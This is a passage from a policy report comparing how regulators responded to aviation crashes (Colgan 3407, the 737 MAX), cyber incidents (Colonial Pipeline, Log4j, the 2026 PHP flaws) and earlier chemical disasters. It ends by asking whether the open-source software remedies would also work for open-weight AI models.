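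The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, had long lobbied Congress for stricter qualifications before the crash, according to *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026), published in the union's own magazine. The House of Representatives passed a bill containing the requirement in October 2009, four months before the Board finished its report. The FAA set up a committee of industry representatives to advise it on first officers' qualifications, but Obama signed the law before the committee reported. In September 2010 the committee proposed that pilots could qualify with 500 hours of actual flying and use academic training to make up the rest, according to AVweb's *Committee Challenges New 1500 Hr Requirement For FO's*. According to the union, the committee affirmed the merit of a minimum number of hours. Both accounts can be true, since the committee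 kept the 1,500-hour total but proposed cutting the flying by two thirds.

The victims' families gave the proposal most of its political force. They lobbied members of Congress in person for "one level of safety", meaning that passengers on regional airlines should be as safe as those on major carriers. This demand was easy to understand and hard to oppose because regional airlines hired the least experienced pilots and paid them badly. The cockpit voice recorder captured the first officer of Flight 3407 saying she had earned $15,800 the year before.

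The families also connect the rule to the crash, pointing out in *Flight 3407 Families Statement on FAA's Denial of Republic Airways Petition* (2022) that Colgan hired the captain with only about 600 hours. The Board's report gives the figure as 618, so the new rule would have kept him out of the airline in 2005. The Board also found that he had not built a good foundation in instrument flying early in his career, which partly supports the families. However, the weakness remained after he had flown more than 2,700 hours for Colgan. To address it, the Board recommended extra training for pilots who fail tests and better records of those failures.

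The first officer's case gives the rule less support. She had 1,470 hours when Colgan hired her, only 30 short of the new minimum. She had gained much of that experience as a flying instructor in Arizona, and she could have met the minimum with one more month of the same kind of flying. Only six of her hours were in actual instrument conditions, when pilots cannot rely on seeing the horizon. A few minutes before the crash, she told the captain that she had never seen icing before she joined Colgan.

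### The rest of the 2010 law

Other parts of the same Act were much closer to the Board's findings, most clearly on pilot training. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), a rule issued in November 2013, requires airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls and to monitor each other and the instruments. It also requires remedial training for pilots who perform poorly. These measures address the errors in the Colgan crash, in which both pilots missed the falling airspeed and one mishandled the stall.

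The Act also required an electronic database of pilots' records, so that an airline can see an applicant's failed tests without relying on the applicant to report them. This measure is well targeted too, but the FAA did not issue the final rule for it until 2021, twelve years after the crash.

Since January 2014, airline pilots on passenger flights have had tighter limits on working hours and a longer minimum rest of ten hours between duties. These rules do not closely match what happened in this crash, because the captain had been off duty for more than 21 hours before he reported for work that day, and the first officer had been off for several days. Their problem was where they slept and how far they had travelled, which a minimum rest period does not control. For this crash, the rest rules are best classed as hazard-level, because they address fatigue, which is a real danger in aviation.

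The 1,500-hour rule also addresses a general hazard at best. Inexperience can plausibly make a crew less safe, but the Board did not list flight hours among the safety issues in the crash.

### Whether the rule saves lives

The FAA had to estimate the law's costs and benefits when it wrote the detailed regulations, *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013). It put the cost of the certificate requirement at $6.4 billion over 20 years, nearly all of it from the 1,500-hour minimum, and listed the benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". Captains already had the certificate, and in most of the accidents the FAA studied, the first officers also had more than 1,500 hours. Congress had allowed the FAA some discretion, which it used to create a restricted certificate that requires 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates with a bachelor's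 degree in aviation and 1,250 for those with a two-year degree. The FAA estimated that these and related concessions would save $2.3 billion.

The same regulations require pilots to take a course in stalls, icing, high-altitude flight and teamwork before getting the certificate. The FAA estimated that this course, together with a requirement that first officers qualify on the specific type of aircraft they fly, would cost about $313 million and produce $577 million in safety benefits. It estimated that the flight-hour requirement would cost more than it returned in benefits.

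Defenders of the rule rely mainly on the safety record. Perkinson counts nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the law and a 99.8 percent fall in the death rate between 2010 and 2024. But the hours requirement took effect only in August 2013, when US passenger airlines had already gone four and a half years without a fatal crash. The Regional Airline Association, which represents the airlines most affected by the rule, makes the same objection to the union's figures. Training, rest rules and safety reporting were also improving, so we can't tell from the drop in deaths how much the 1,500-hour requirement contributed.

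The critics' evidence is also incomplete. They often note that only seven of the 31 airline accidents in the FAA's analysis involved a first officer with fewer than 1,500 hours, but that proportion means little without knowing how many flights had such a first officer. If one flight in ten did, these first officers were involved in more than twice their share of accidents. The FAA also judged that the full package of rules would have been highly effective against three of the accidents. In those three, neither pilot met the new minimum for their position, and the FAA concluded that more experience would have affected the outcome.

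The hours rule may also have indirect benefits. The Air Current, an aviation news service, argues that the focus on hours misses the main lessons of Colgan, but that the rule may have given pilots more power to push back against their employers. Scarcity also raises pilots' pay. *Aviation Workforce* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the average starting rate for first officers at regional airlines rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024. Better-paid pilots can more easily afford a proper bed before a flight. However, the GAO links the rise to airlines competing for pilots after the pandemic, so the hours rule explains only part of it. The union has an interest in keeping pilots scarce, so its safety claims need careful checking, though that interest doesn't prove them wrong.

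Regional airlines say small towns are losing air service because of the rule. One large airline told the GAO that it had withdrawn regional flights from 29 airports in 2022 because it lacked pilots. But airlines had encouraged early retirement in 2020, and the supply of pilots has since recovered. The GAO found that the number of certificates grew by about 10 percent between 2017 and 2024.

### The rule in 2026

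The 1,500-hour rule is still in force, and its opponents have mostly tried to widen the exceptions. In 2022 Republic Airways, a large regional carrier, asked to hire graduates of its own flight school with 750 hours, the minimum for military pilots. The FAA refused, saying this "would adversely affect safety" (Fortune, 2022). In 2023 the House voted to remove a provision that would have let pilots count more simulator time towards the total, and the Families of Flight 3407 publicly thanked the members who led the effort.

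Bryan Bedford, whom President Trump later nominated to lead the FAA, was Republic's chief executive when it made its request. At his confirmation hearing in June 2025, Bedford declined to commit to keeping the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (2025). The Senate confirmed him 53 to 43. That December he told senators that he supported the 1,500-hour requirement together with structured training.

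The exceptions could still grow. A 2024 law required the FAA to set up an Enhanced Qualification Program, in which airlines would give extra training to pilots seeking the restricted certificate. The program's requirements were due in November 2024, but in February 2026 FAA officials told the GAO that they had drawn them up internally and had no date for issuing them. SkyWest has set up a subsidiary that avoids the 1,500-hour requirement for first officers by flying 30-seat jets under the rules for commuter airlines.

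### Why one 737 MAX crash was not enough

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Regulators let the MAX keep flying after the first crash but grounded it worldwide within days of the second, although the same software had pushed both aircraft down.

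The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, and in some manoeuvres they made the nose tend to rise. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, so MCAS acted as if the aircraft was about to stall and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

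Within days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA knew that a bad sensor reading could set off repeated nose-down commands. They could respond without grounding the plane because pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which was to cut power to its motor. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of this procedure. The order did not name MCAS, and many pilots learned only afterwards that the system existed.

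The circumstances also allowed a reassuring explanation of the crash. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and its mechanics had failed to fix the fault. The day before, another crew had met the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor. People could conclude that a well-run airline with competent pilots would fly the plane safely, much as Americans had concluded about Bhopal that a well-run plant would not leak.

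In December 2018, the FAA's own staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

The Ethiopian crash made that story untenable. The aircraft was new, the airline had a good reputation, and the crew had cut the power to the motor as the procedure required. They then could not move the stabiliser by hand because the plane was flying too fast. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA held out until 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage showed how similar the two flights had been. The American ban lasted 20 months.

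### Causes of the crashes and the 2020 law

Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation and the country that built it takes part. Indonesia's investigators published their final report in October 2019 and Ethiopia's in December 2022. The NTSB assisted both, and in September 2019 it issued its own recommendations on how Boeing and the FAA had judged pilots' reactions. It later objected publicly that the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew. An international panel of regulators, the Transportation Department's inspector general and the House transport committee also investigated.

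Four conditions recur in their findings. MCAS relied on one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. It tested this assumption without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

Boeing also withheld information. It made MCAS considerably more powerful during development without making this clear to everyone at the FAA who needed to know, and it got the FAA to agree to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

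The last condition was delegation. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying their aircraft on its behalf, much as AI developers test their own models. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress had told the FAA to expand delegation further in a law signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

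The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, reversed that trend. The table lists the act's main provisions and the FAA's order on repairing the MAX next to the causes.

| Contributing factor | Measure | Class |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | FAA order of November 2020: the software must compare both sensors and act only once each time | On-target |
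| Wrong assumptions about pilots | The FAA must check such assumptions before it delegates decisions on critical systems | On-target |
| Information withheld | Manufacturers must disclose systems that move the controls without a pilot's command, with penalties for concealment | On-target |
| Delegated certification | The FAA approves each delegated employee, and managers may not interfere with their work | On-target |
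| Confusing alarms in the cockpit | Newly certified airliners must have a modern alerting system from the end of 2022 | On-target |

The FAA's repair order most closely matched the immediate cause. The Act addressed the process that had approved the design, and it would have applied to any manufacturer and any flawed system.

### Delays, exemptions and another accident

Congress loosened the alerting requirement before the requirement had blocked any aircraft. When the deadline arrived in December 2022, Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. The company argued that different cockpits within one family would confuse pilots, and Congress exempted both versions. In return, Congress required Boeing to improve the angle-of-attack system across the MAX fleet and give pilots a way to silence false stall warnings. Relatives of people who died in the Ethiopian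 crash opposed the exemption. The compromise was defensible, since the improvements addressed what had confused the crews and covered aircraft already in service.

The FAA was slow to carry out other provisions. The Act ordered an expert panel to review the safety culture at manufacturers, but the FAA did not appoint its members until January 2023. Another section required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. The FAA finished the rule implementing that section in April 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply.

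On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place, and the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training and supervision of factory workers as well as weak FAA oversight. The 2020 law dealt mostly with design, and this was a production failure, so the accident does not show that the law missed its target. It does suggest that Boeing's management had problems that the certification reforms did not reach. In February 2024, the expert panel reported that Boeing's managers and workforce had very different views of the company's safety culture, and that delegated employees could still face retaliation.

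The FAA has since begun to delegate more to Boeing again. It took over the final approval of each new MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of those approvals.

### Why the two laws differ

Timing explains only part of the difference. The House added the 1,500-hour requirement to its bill while the NTSB was still investigating, after a public hearing had drawn attention to the crew's pay, commuting and failed tests. But the Act became law six months after the NTSB's report, so Congress had time to remove the requirement. The MAX law came 21 months after the second crash, and the House committee that helped write it had spent much of that time investigating. Congress passed it before the Ethiopian report came out, but this hardly mattered because the role of MCAS had been clear for more than a year.

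The hours rule benefited from being simple. A parent who has lost a daughter can ask a senator to support a single number and can tell at once if someone tries to lower it. The rule also needed no further work from the FAA, while the pilot records database took eleven years from the Act to the final rule. But simplicity does not always protect a rule from later changes. The alerting deadline in the MAX law was just as simple, and Congress gave way on it first because keeping it would have delayed two aircraft that Boeing's customers had already ordered.

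The campaigners and their proposals better explain the different outcomes. Victims' families campaigned with determination after both disasters. After Colgan, the families and a powerful union wanted the same ready-made measure, and the union's members stood to gain from it. The cost fell on regional airlines, which had little public sympathy after the crash. After the MAX crashes, no comparable group had a simple numerical requirement to propose. Families and the committee's investigators concentrated on delegation, which the inspector general had already criticised.

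The type of cause also affected what Congress could do. Congress cannot legislate how a startled pilot will react, so the best it could do after Colgan was tell the FAA to improve training. The MAX crashes came largely from choices by one manufacturer and one federal agency, and Congress could directly change the rules for both.

A permanent investigator makes it easier to see when a safety measure falls short, but someone still has to push for the investigator's recommendations. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB investigated, and in May 2026 Bryan Bedford told a Senate subcommittee how the FAA was responding to the NTSB's final report (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford*, 2026). Four months later, the victims' families were still urging Congress and regulators to act (Associated Press, *Families of the 67 who died in last year's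 midair collision*, 2026).

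## Cyber incidents: Colonial Pipeline and the Log4j flaw in open-source software

Until 2021 the United States had no counterpart to the NTSB for computer attacks. President Biden ordered his government to set one up in May of that year, while filling stations across the Southeast were running out of fuel after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. The board first investigated a flaw in Log4j, a free software component. Log4j is the closest of the older cases to the dispute over open-weight models, because anyone can copy the code and nobody knows who has done so.

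### How one password stopped a pipeline

Colonial's pipeline supplies nearly half of the East Coast's gasoline and jet fuel, according to WCLK (2021). Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned* reports that hackers got into the company's network on 29 April 2021 through an old remote-access account. The account was on a virtual private network, which lets staff reach internal systems from home, and Colonial had not meant it to still be in use. It lacked multifactor authentication, a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, that stops a thief who has only the password. The password was hard to guess, and a month later the company still did not know how the hackers had obtained it.

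The hackers belonged to DarkSide, a criminal group operating in Russia, and used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Staff discovered the attack at 5 a.m. on 7 May and had shut down the entire pipeline by 6:10, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. The ransomware had hit Colonial's business computers, not the equipment that moves the fuel, but the company stopped the pipeline as a precaution because it could not tell how far the hackers had got. It did not begin restarting the pipeline until 12 May. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, which made the shortages worse. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, most of which the Justice Department later recovered, according to Fortune (2021).

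No independent body published a full investigation, so this account of the causes relies on the chief executive's testimony and on regulators. The hackers got in through the forgotten account, which had no second login step. Colonial shut the pipeline down because it was not confident that the damage would stay on the business side. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, partly because Colonial had not planned properly for restarting the pipeline by hand, which the regulator said had added to the shortages. The region's dependence on a single pipeline also contributed to the shortages.

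### An order written for an earlier breach

Biden signed his executive order on cybersecurity on 12 May, five days after the shutdown. The White House (2021) introduced it by citing the recent SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange and Colonial Pipeline incidents. But Good Morning America's *Biden signs executive order to improve government response to cyberattacks* reported that an official had told reporters the administration had been working on the order since its second week in office. The Record's *How Biden's new executive order plans to prevent another SolarWinds attack* judged that the drafters were thinking more about a repeat of SolarWinds than about an attack like the one on Colonial.

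SolarWinds sells network-management software. Hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, slipped malicious code into one of its updates, and thousands of customers installed the update because they trusted the company. The hackers then got into the Treasury, the Justice Department and other agencies. The security company FireEye exposed the operation in December 2020, about 14 months after the hackers first got into SolarWinds' systems.

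The order's main provisions fit that breach. The federal standards agency would write security guidelines for software sold to the government. Suppliers would provide a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. Contractors would have to share information about breaches, and agencies would have to adopt multifactor authentication and encryption within 180 days. A Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB, would investigate major incidents.

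Most of these measures address the weaknesses behind the SolarWinds breach, but they respond to the general hazard of cyberattacks rather than to the specific causes of the Colonial attack. The multifactor authentication requirement addressed the weakness that let DarkSide in, but it applied to federal agencies and not to a privately owned pipeline. The secure software guidelines would not have helped either, since the hackers logged in with a valid password.

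Officials nevertheless drew a causal link between the two. One told reporters that "Colonial fundamentally was an IT incident" and that the order would make IT software more secure. S&P Global reported that an official also named poor software and a lax attitude to security as common threads in both attacks. Lax security was common to both, but nothing in the public account of Colonial points to poor software.

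The order is therefore a clear example of a ready-made proposal, and a fairly good one. Its drafters had spent months studying a different disaster before the pipeline shutdown drew attention to their work. The White House acknowledged that private companies run most critical infrastructure and that federal action alone would not be enough.

### Rules for pipeline operators

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, issued the measures that best fitted the Colonial attack. Until then it had relied on voluntary guidelines. At the end of May 2021 it issued a directive requiring operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, keep a security coordinator on call at all times and check their defences against those guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware.

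TSA kept most of the second directive confidential. Operators complained that it was rigid and that rules written for office computers could disrupt the machinery that moves fuel, where an update may mean stopping the line. In July 2022 TSA rewrote it to set out the results operators had to achieve and let each one propose how to achieve them, subject to TSA's approval. Operators had to control access, watch for intrusions, install security updates according to risk, and separate their networks so that fuel could keep flowing if hackers got into the business systems.

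These directives are on-target. The access rules address how the hackers got in, and the separation of networks addresses why Colonial shut down. No measure did much to reduce the East Coast's dependence on one pipeline, which is a matter for energy policy.

TSA could move within weeks because Congress had given it the power to issue emergency security directives without first asking for public comment. OSHA had no such power after the explosion at West, and it lost in court when it tried to skip the full procedure. Because TSA moved so quickly, it consulted the industry properly only after the first version had caused trouble. Each directive lasts only a year, so TSA has had to keep renewing them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

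### A reporting law still waiting for its rule

In March 2022, ten months after the shutdown, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Companies that run essential services will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. A cyber policy commission that Congress had set up recommended a national reporting law in March 2020, before the Colonial attack and nine months before the SolarWinds hack was discovered. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the law to both SolarWinds and Colonial, and adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it seem more urgent.

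For Colonial, incident reporting is a hazard-level measure. The company told the FBI the day it discovered the attack, so a missing report did not contribute to the shutdown. Reports can still help the next victim, because attackers often reuse their methods. The government would also learn from reports how common such attacks are.

The law depends on a detailed rule that CISA has not yet brought into force. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for finalizing it. Many commenters wanted it to cover fewer companies and to match other federal reporting rules more closely. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than five years after the shutdown, most private operators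 of critical infrastructure can still choose whether to report an attack to CISA. Pipeline operators are an exception because of TSA's directive.

### A flaw in almost everybody's software

Most programs keep a log of what they do, such as who signed in, what failed and what a user typed. Programmers rarely write the logging code themselves. Those who work in the Java language often use Log4j, which volunteers maintain under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Log4j is open-source software, meaning that anyone may read, use and change the code free of charge.

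In July 2013 Log4j's volunteer maintainers accepted a new feature from an outside contributor. It made Log4j treat certain pieces of text in the messages it logged as instructions to look something up, if necessary on another computer, and Log4j could run whatever code came back. An attacker therefore only had to get a system to log a line the attacker had written, perhaps by typing it into a search box or login form, and the system would fetch and run the attacker's program. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

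The most detailed account, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), explains why such a small component mattered so much. Log4j was free and worked well, so developers built it into thousands of other packages, which other developers then built into their own products. By mid-December 2021, almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it. A hospital might run a scheduling system whose maker had bought a reporting tool that contained Log4j, without either of them knowing. Apache could not warn them because people download open-source code without registering or paying, so no customer list exists.

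An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. Log4j's developers work in public, so anyone could see the draft fixes from 29 November. On 9 December a Chinese security company published a post about the flaw, possibly after studying a test version of the fix, and Apache released the fixed version the next day, earlier than planned. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, and organisations that had just finished updating had to update again.

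### What the Review Board found

Biden's order had told the new board to begin with SolarWinds, but the Department of Homeland Security gave it Log4j instead. The board spoke to or gathered data from nearly 80 organisations and published its report in July 2022, seven months after the flaw became public. It had no power to compel anyone to cooperate, and several companies did not respond.

Log4j's developers said automated testing would not have caught the flaw. The board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security risks of the new feature could have found it in 2013, but the volunteers had no resources for such a review. Researchers at a large security conference showed in 2016 how attackers could abuse the same Java lookup function, but the feature stayed in Log4j for five more years.

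The board also found that, once the flaw was public, the organisations that coped best already knew what software they had, but few organisations knew this. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Software bills of materials, which list the components in a program, should have helped. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that used them, and none reported having found Log4j that way. The lists were too inconsistent for a computer to search reliably.

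Attackers did less damage than many experts had predicted, and the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure using Log4j. It could not be sure, because many organisations did not record such attacks and reporting was largely voluntary. The board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

The report also warns about rules that punish people who find flaws. Chinese regulations require companies to report flaws in their own products to the government within two days. Alibaba told the ministry 19 days after it told Apache, and press reports said the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company, though the board could not confirm the reason. The board feared that such rules could give the Chinese government time to exploit a flaw before anyone fixed it, and that researchers might stop going to the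 maintainers first.

Most of the 19 recommendations concern inventories, training, better software bills of materials and money for open-source maintainers. None would limit who may publish open-source code. The closest to a restriction is a proposal that the government buy as little software as possible from vendors that cannot list its components.

In a later review of its own work, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) asked for the structure, authority and resources to be "built to last", but it did not get them. In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board had completed three reviews and was working on a fourth, about Chinese hackers' intrusions into American telephone companies. A new administration could dismiss its members with a memo because the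 board was created by executive order, whereas Congress had created the NTSB by law.

### Why governments chose support

Without waiting for the board, the White House met with large technology companies and open-source organisations on 13 January 2022 to discuss how to prevent such flaws, find them sooner and distribute fixes faster. In May, the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body founded in 2020, published a two-year plan for about $150 million of work, including training, code audits and better software bills of materials. A group of companies initially pledged about $30 million. Germany also set up a public fund that year, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for work on open-source software.

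In September 2022, US Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced the Securing Open Source Software Act, which would have directed CISA to hire open-source specialists and assess the risks of the components that federal agencies use. Portman had earlier criticised Colonial's lack of a second login step as a failure of "basic cybersecurity hygiene", according to Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response*. The bill passed committee but never became law, even after Peters reintroduced it with Senator Josh Hawley in 2023. CISA still took up some of its aims, publishing a plan for open-source security that September.

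Users of Log4j came under the strongest pressure. CISA gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. The Federal Trade Commission warned companies that it would pursue those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. The board heard anecdotal reports that this warning prompted a good deal of repair work.

| Contributing factor | Measure | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers lacked money and security expertise | Industry plan and grants, German public fund | On-target |
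| Nobody knew where Log4j was running | Bills of materials, first required for federal suppliers by the 2021 order | On-target, but proposed before the flaw came to light |
| Organisations were slow to update | CISA's emergency directive and the trade commission's warning | On-target |
| Federal agencies relied on code whose risks nobody had assessed | Securing Open Source Software Act | On-target, but never adopted |

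Every row is on-target, partly because the board's findings were broad. Funding remained the weak point because American companies that profited from Log4j had no duty to help maintain it, and the grants were small and mostly temporary.

The response took this form partly because the prevailing account of the flaw's cause was sympathetic to the unpaid volunteers who maintained a component that some of the world's richest companies relied on. That made it difficult to argue for restricting the volunteers. Restriction would also have hurt almost everyone, including the government, which both uses and writes a great deal of open-source software. The Defense Department raised security concerns about such code in a January 2022 memorandum but did not tell its staff to stop using it.

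Closed software did not look safer either, because the other two major incidents of the period, SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange, both involved commercial products with private code. In addition, an industry organisation already had proposals for funding open-source software, while nobody had a serious proposal for restricting it.

### Europe's category for open-source stewards

The European Union went further and covered open source in binding law. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost all products with software that companies sell in Europe. The European Commission's president announced the plan in September 2021, before Log4j, so the Act is another proposal that predated the incident. The Commission published its draft a year later.

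That draft exempted open-source software only when it was developed outside a commercial activity. In 2023, open-source foundations protested that this wording was too vague. Many projects accept donations, sell support or employ a few developers, and the foundations feared that a volunteer project could end up with a manufacturer's legal duties. Lawmakers responded by creating a separate category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but do not sell it as their own product. The Apache Software Foundation is an obvious candidate.

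Stewards have light duties. They must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, where they are involved in development, report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Authorities cannot fine stewards under the Act. Individuals who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under it.

Most of the obligations in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act fall on manufacturers, which can face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. They must check the components they put into their products, including open-source ones, keep a bill of materials, provide security updates and tell a component's maintainers when they find a flaw in it. These rules address the Log4j problem by making companies that sell software responsible for knowing what is in it, but they don't require those companies to pay the maintainers. The reporting duties start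 in September 2026 and most of the rest in December 2027, six years after Log4j, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The next comparable flaws were in PHP, the open-source language behind about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker without an account take control of a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one of them, in which a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind incomplete data that PHP later treated as valid.

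Both PHP flaws were more than a decade old. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but they did not seem exploitable and nobody fixed them. In 2026 another team, at the security company Calif, used AI to turn them into working attacks. The audits that led to the reports used closed models from OpenAI and Google, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said that AI had found the problem before attackers did. AI does appear to have found it first, but Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026).

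Much of what followed resembled Log4j. News of the flaws leaked, and the developers had to release the fixes early. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked, which suggests that they still lacked a list of the software they ran, despite years of promoting software bills of materials. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites. On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one caused by an incomplete repair in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

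Mass attacks did not follow. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. As with Log4j, it is hard to know whether the danger was smaller than it looked or quick updates prevented the attacks. Whittaker leans towards the second explanation.

The case also tests whether support for maintainers is enough. In May 2026, five months before the emergency, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant to help PHP projects deal with flaws found by AI tools and a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. The grant paid for one full-time engineer for six months. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had funded an audit of PHP's core the year before, but both flaws remained afterward. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), the foundation said that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding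 by consensus had slowed work on one of the flaws for months. It responded by changing how it makes security decisions and asking the organisations that depend on PHP for steady funding. The Review Board had made the same diagnosis of Log4j in 2022, and the funding was evidently still too small for the problem.

### How far the comparison with open weights goes

Like Log4j, open-weight models can be copied freely, and no one knows who all their users are. Companies also build them into products whose buyers may never learn which model is inside, and outsiders help improve them by testing them, reporting weaknesses and releasing modified versions. Some of the remedies for flaws like Log4j's therefore also suit open-weight models. A company that sells a product built on one could be required to check the model first and record which one it uses, much as the Cyber Resilience Act requires for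 software components.

A flaw in Log4j is easier to repair than a dangerous ability in an open-weight model. A programmer can find the faulty lines in Log4j, replace them and publish a version that does everything useful the old one did. Nobody can reliably remove a dangerous ability from a model this way, because it is spread across billions of parameters. The knowledge of software that lets a model repair flaws also lets it exploit them.

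Releasing a safer version of an open-weight model would not prevent deliberate misuse of the old one, even if developers could make a safer version. An organisation running an old copy of Log4j is itself at risk, so it has every reason to update, and the unpatched copies that the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected to last a decade remain mostly through neglect. Someone who wants a model for its ability to do harm would keep the old copy. Because a fix would reach only people who did not intend harm, many of the restrictions proposed for open-weight models apply before release.

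The distinction depends on whom the defect harms. If an open-weight model gives its own users bad medical advice or leaks their data, they will want the corrected version, and the Log4j approach should work about as well as it does for code. If the model helps its user attack other people, the fix has to be made outside the model. That was possible in the PHP case because defenders could fix the software that AI had learned to break into.

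The political response to an incident involving an open-weight model may also differ. The volunteers who published Log4j had earned little or nothing from it. The publishers of the most capable open-weight models are mostly large companies, several of them Chinese, and they cannot count on the same sympathy.

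## When rules made after a disaster address its causes

The chemical, aviation and software cases together led to dozens of measures. This table shows the highest-profile measure from each case and whether it acts on a contributing factor.

| Event | Main contributing factors | Headline measure | Delay | Proposed before? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | Safety equipment out of use, homes beside the plant, unprepared residents | Right-to-know Act | 22 months | Yes | Emergency planning on-target, emissions inventory off-target |
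| Colgan 3407, 2009 | Pilots missed the falling airspeed, captain mishandled the stall | 1,500 flight hours for co-pilots | 18 months | Yes | Hazard-level at best |
| West, 2013 | Wooden storage, combustible seed, poorly informed responders | EPA rule of 2017 | 45 months | Several parts | Hazard-level |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Single sensor, wrong assumptions about pilots, withheld information, delegated certification | Aircraft certification Act | 21 months after the second crash | Criticism, but no finished proposal | On-target |
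| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Forgotten account with no second login step, doubt about whether the attack would spread | Executive order on cybersecurity | 5 days | Yes | Hazard-level |
| Log4j, 2021 | Volunteers without money, users who did not know they ran it | Industry funding plan | 5 months | In outline | On-target |

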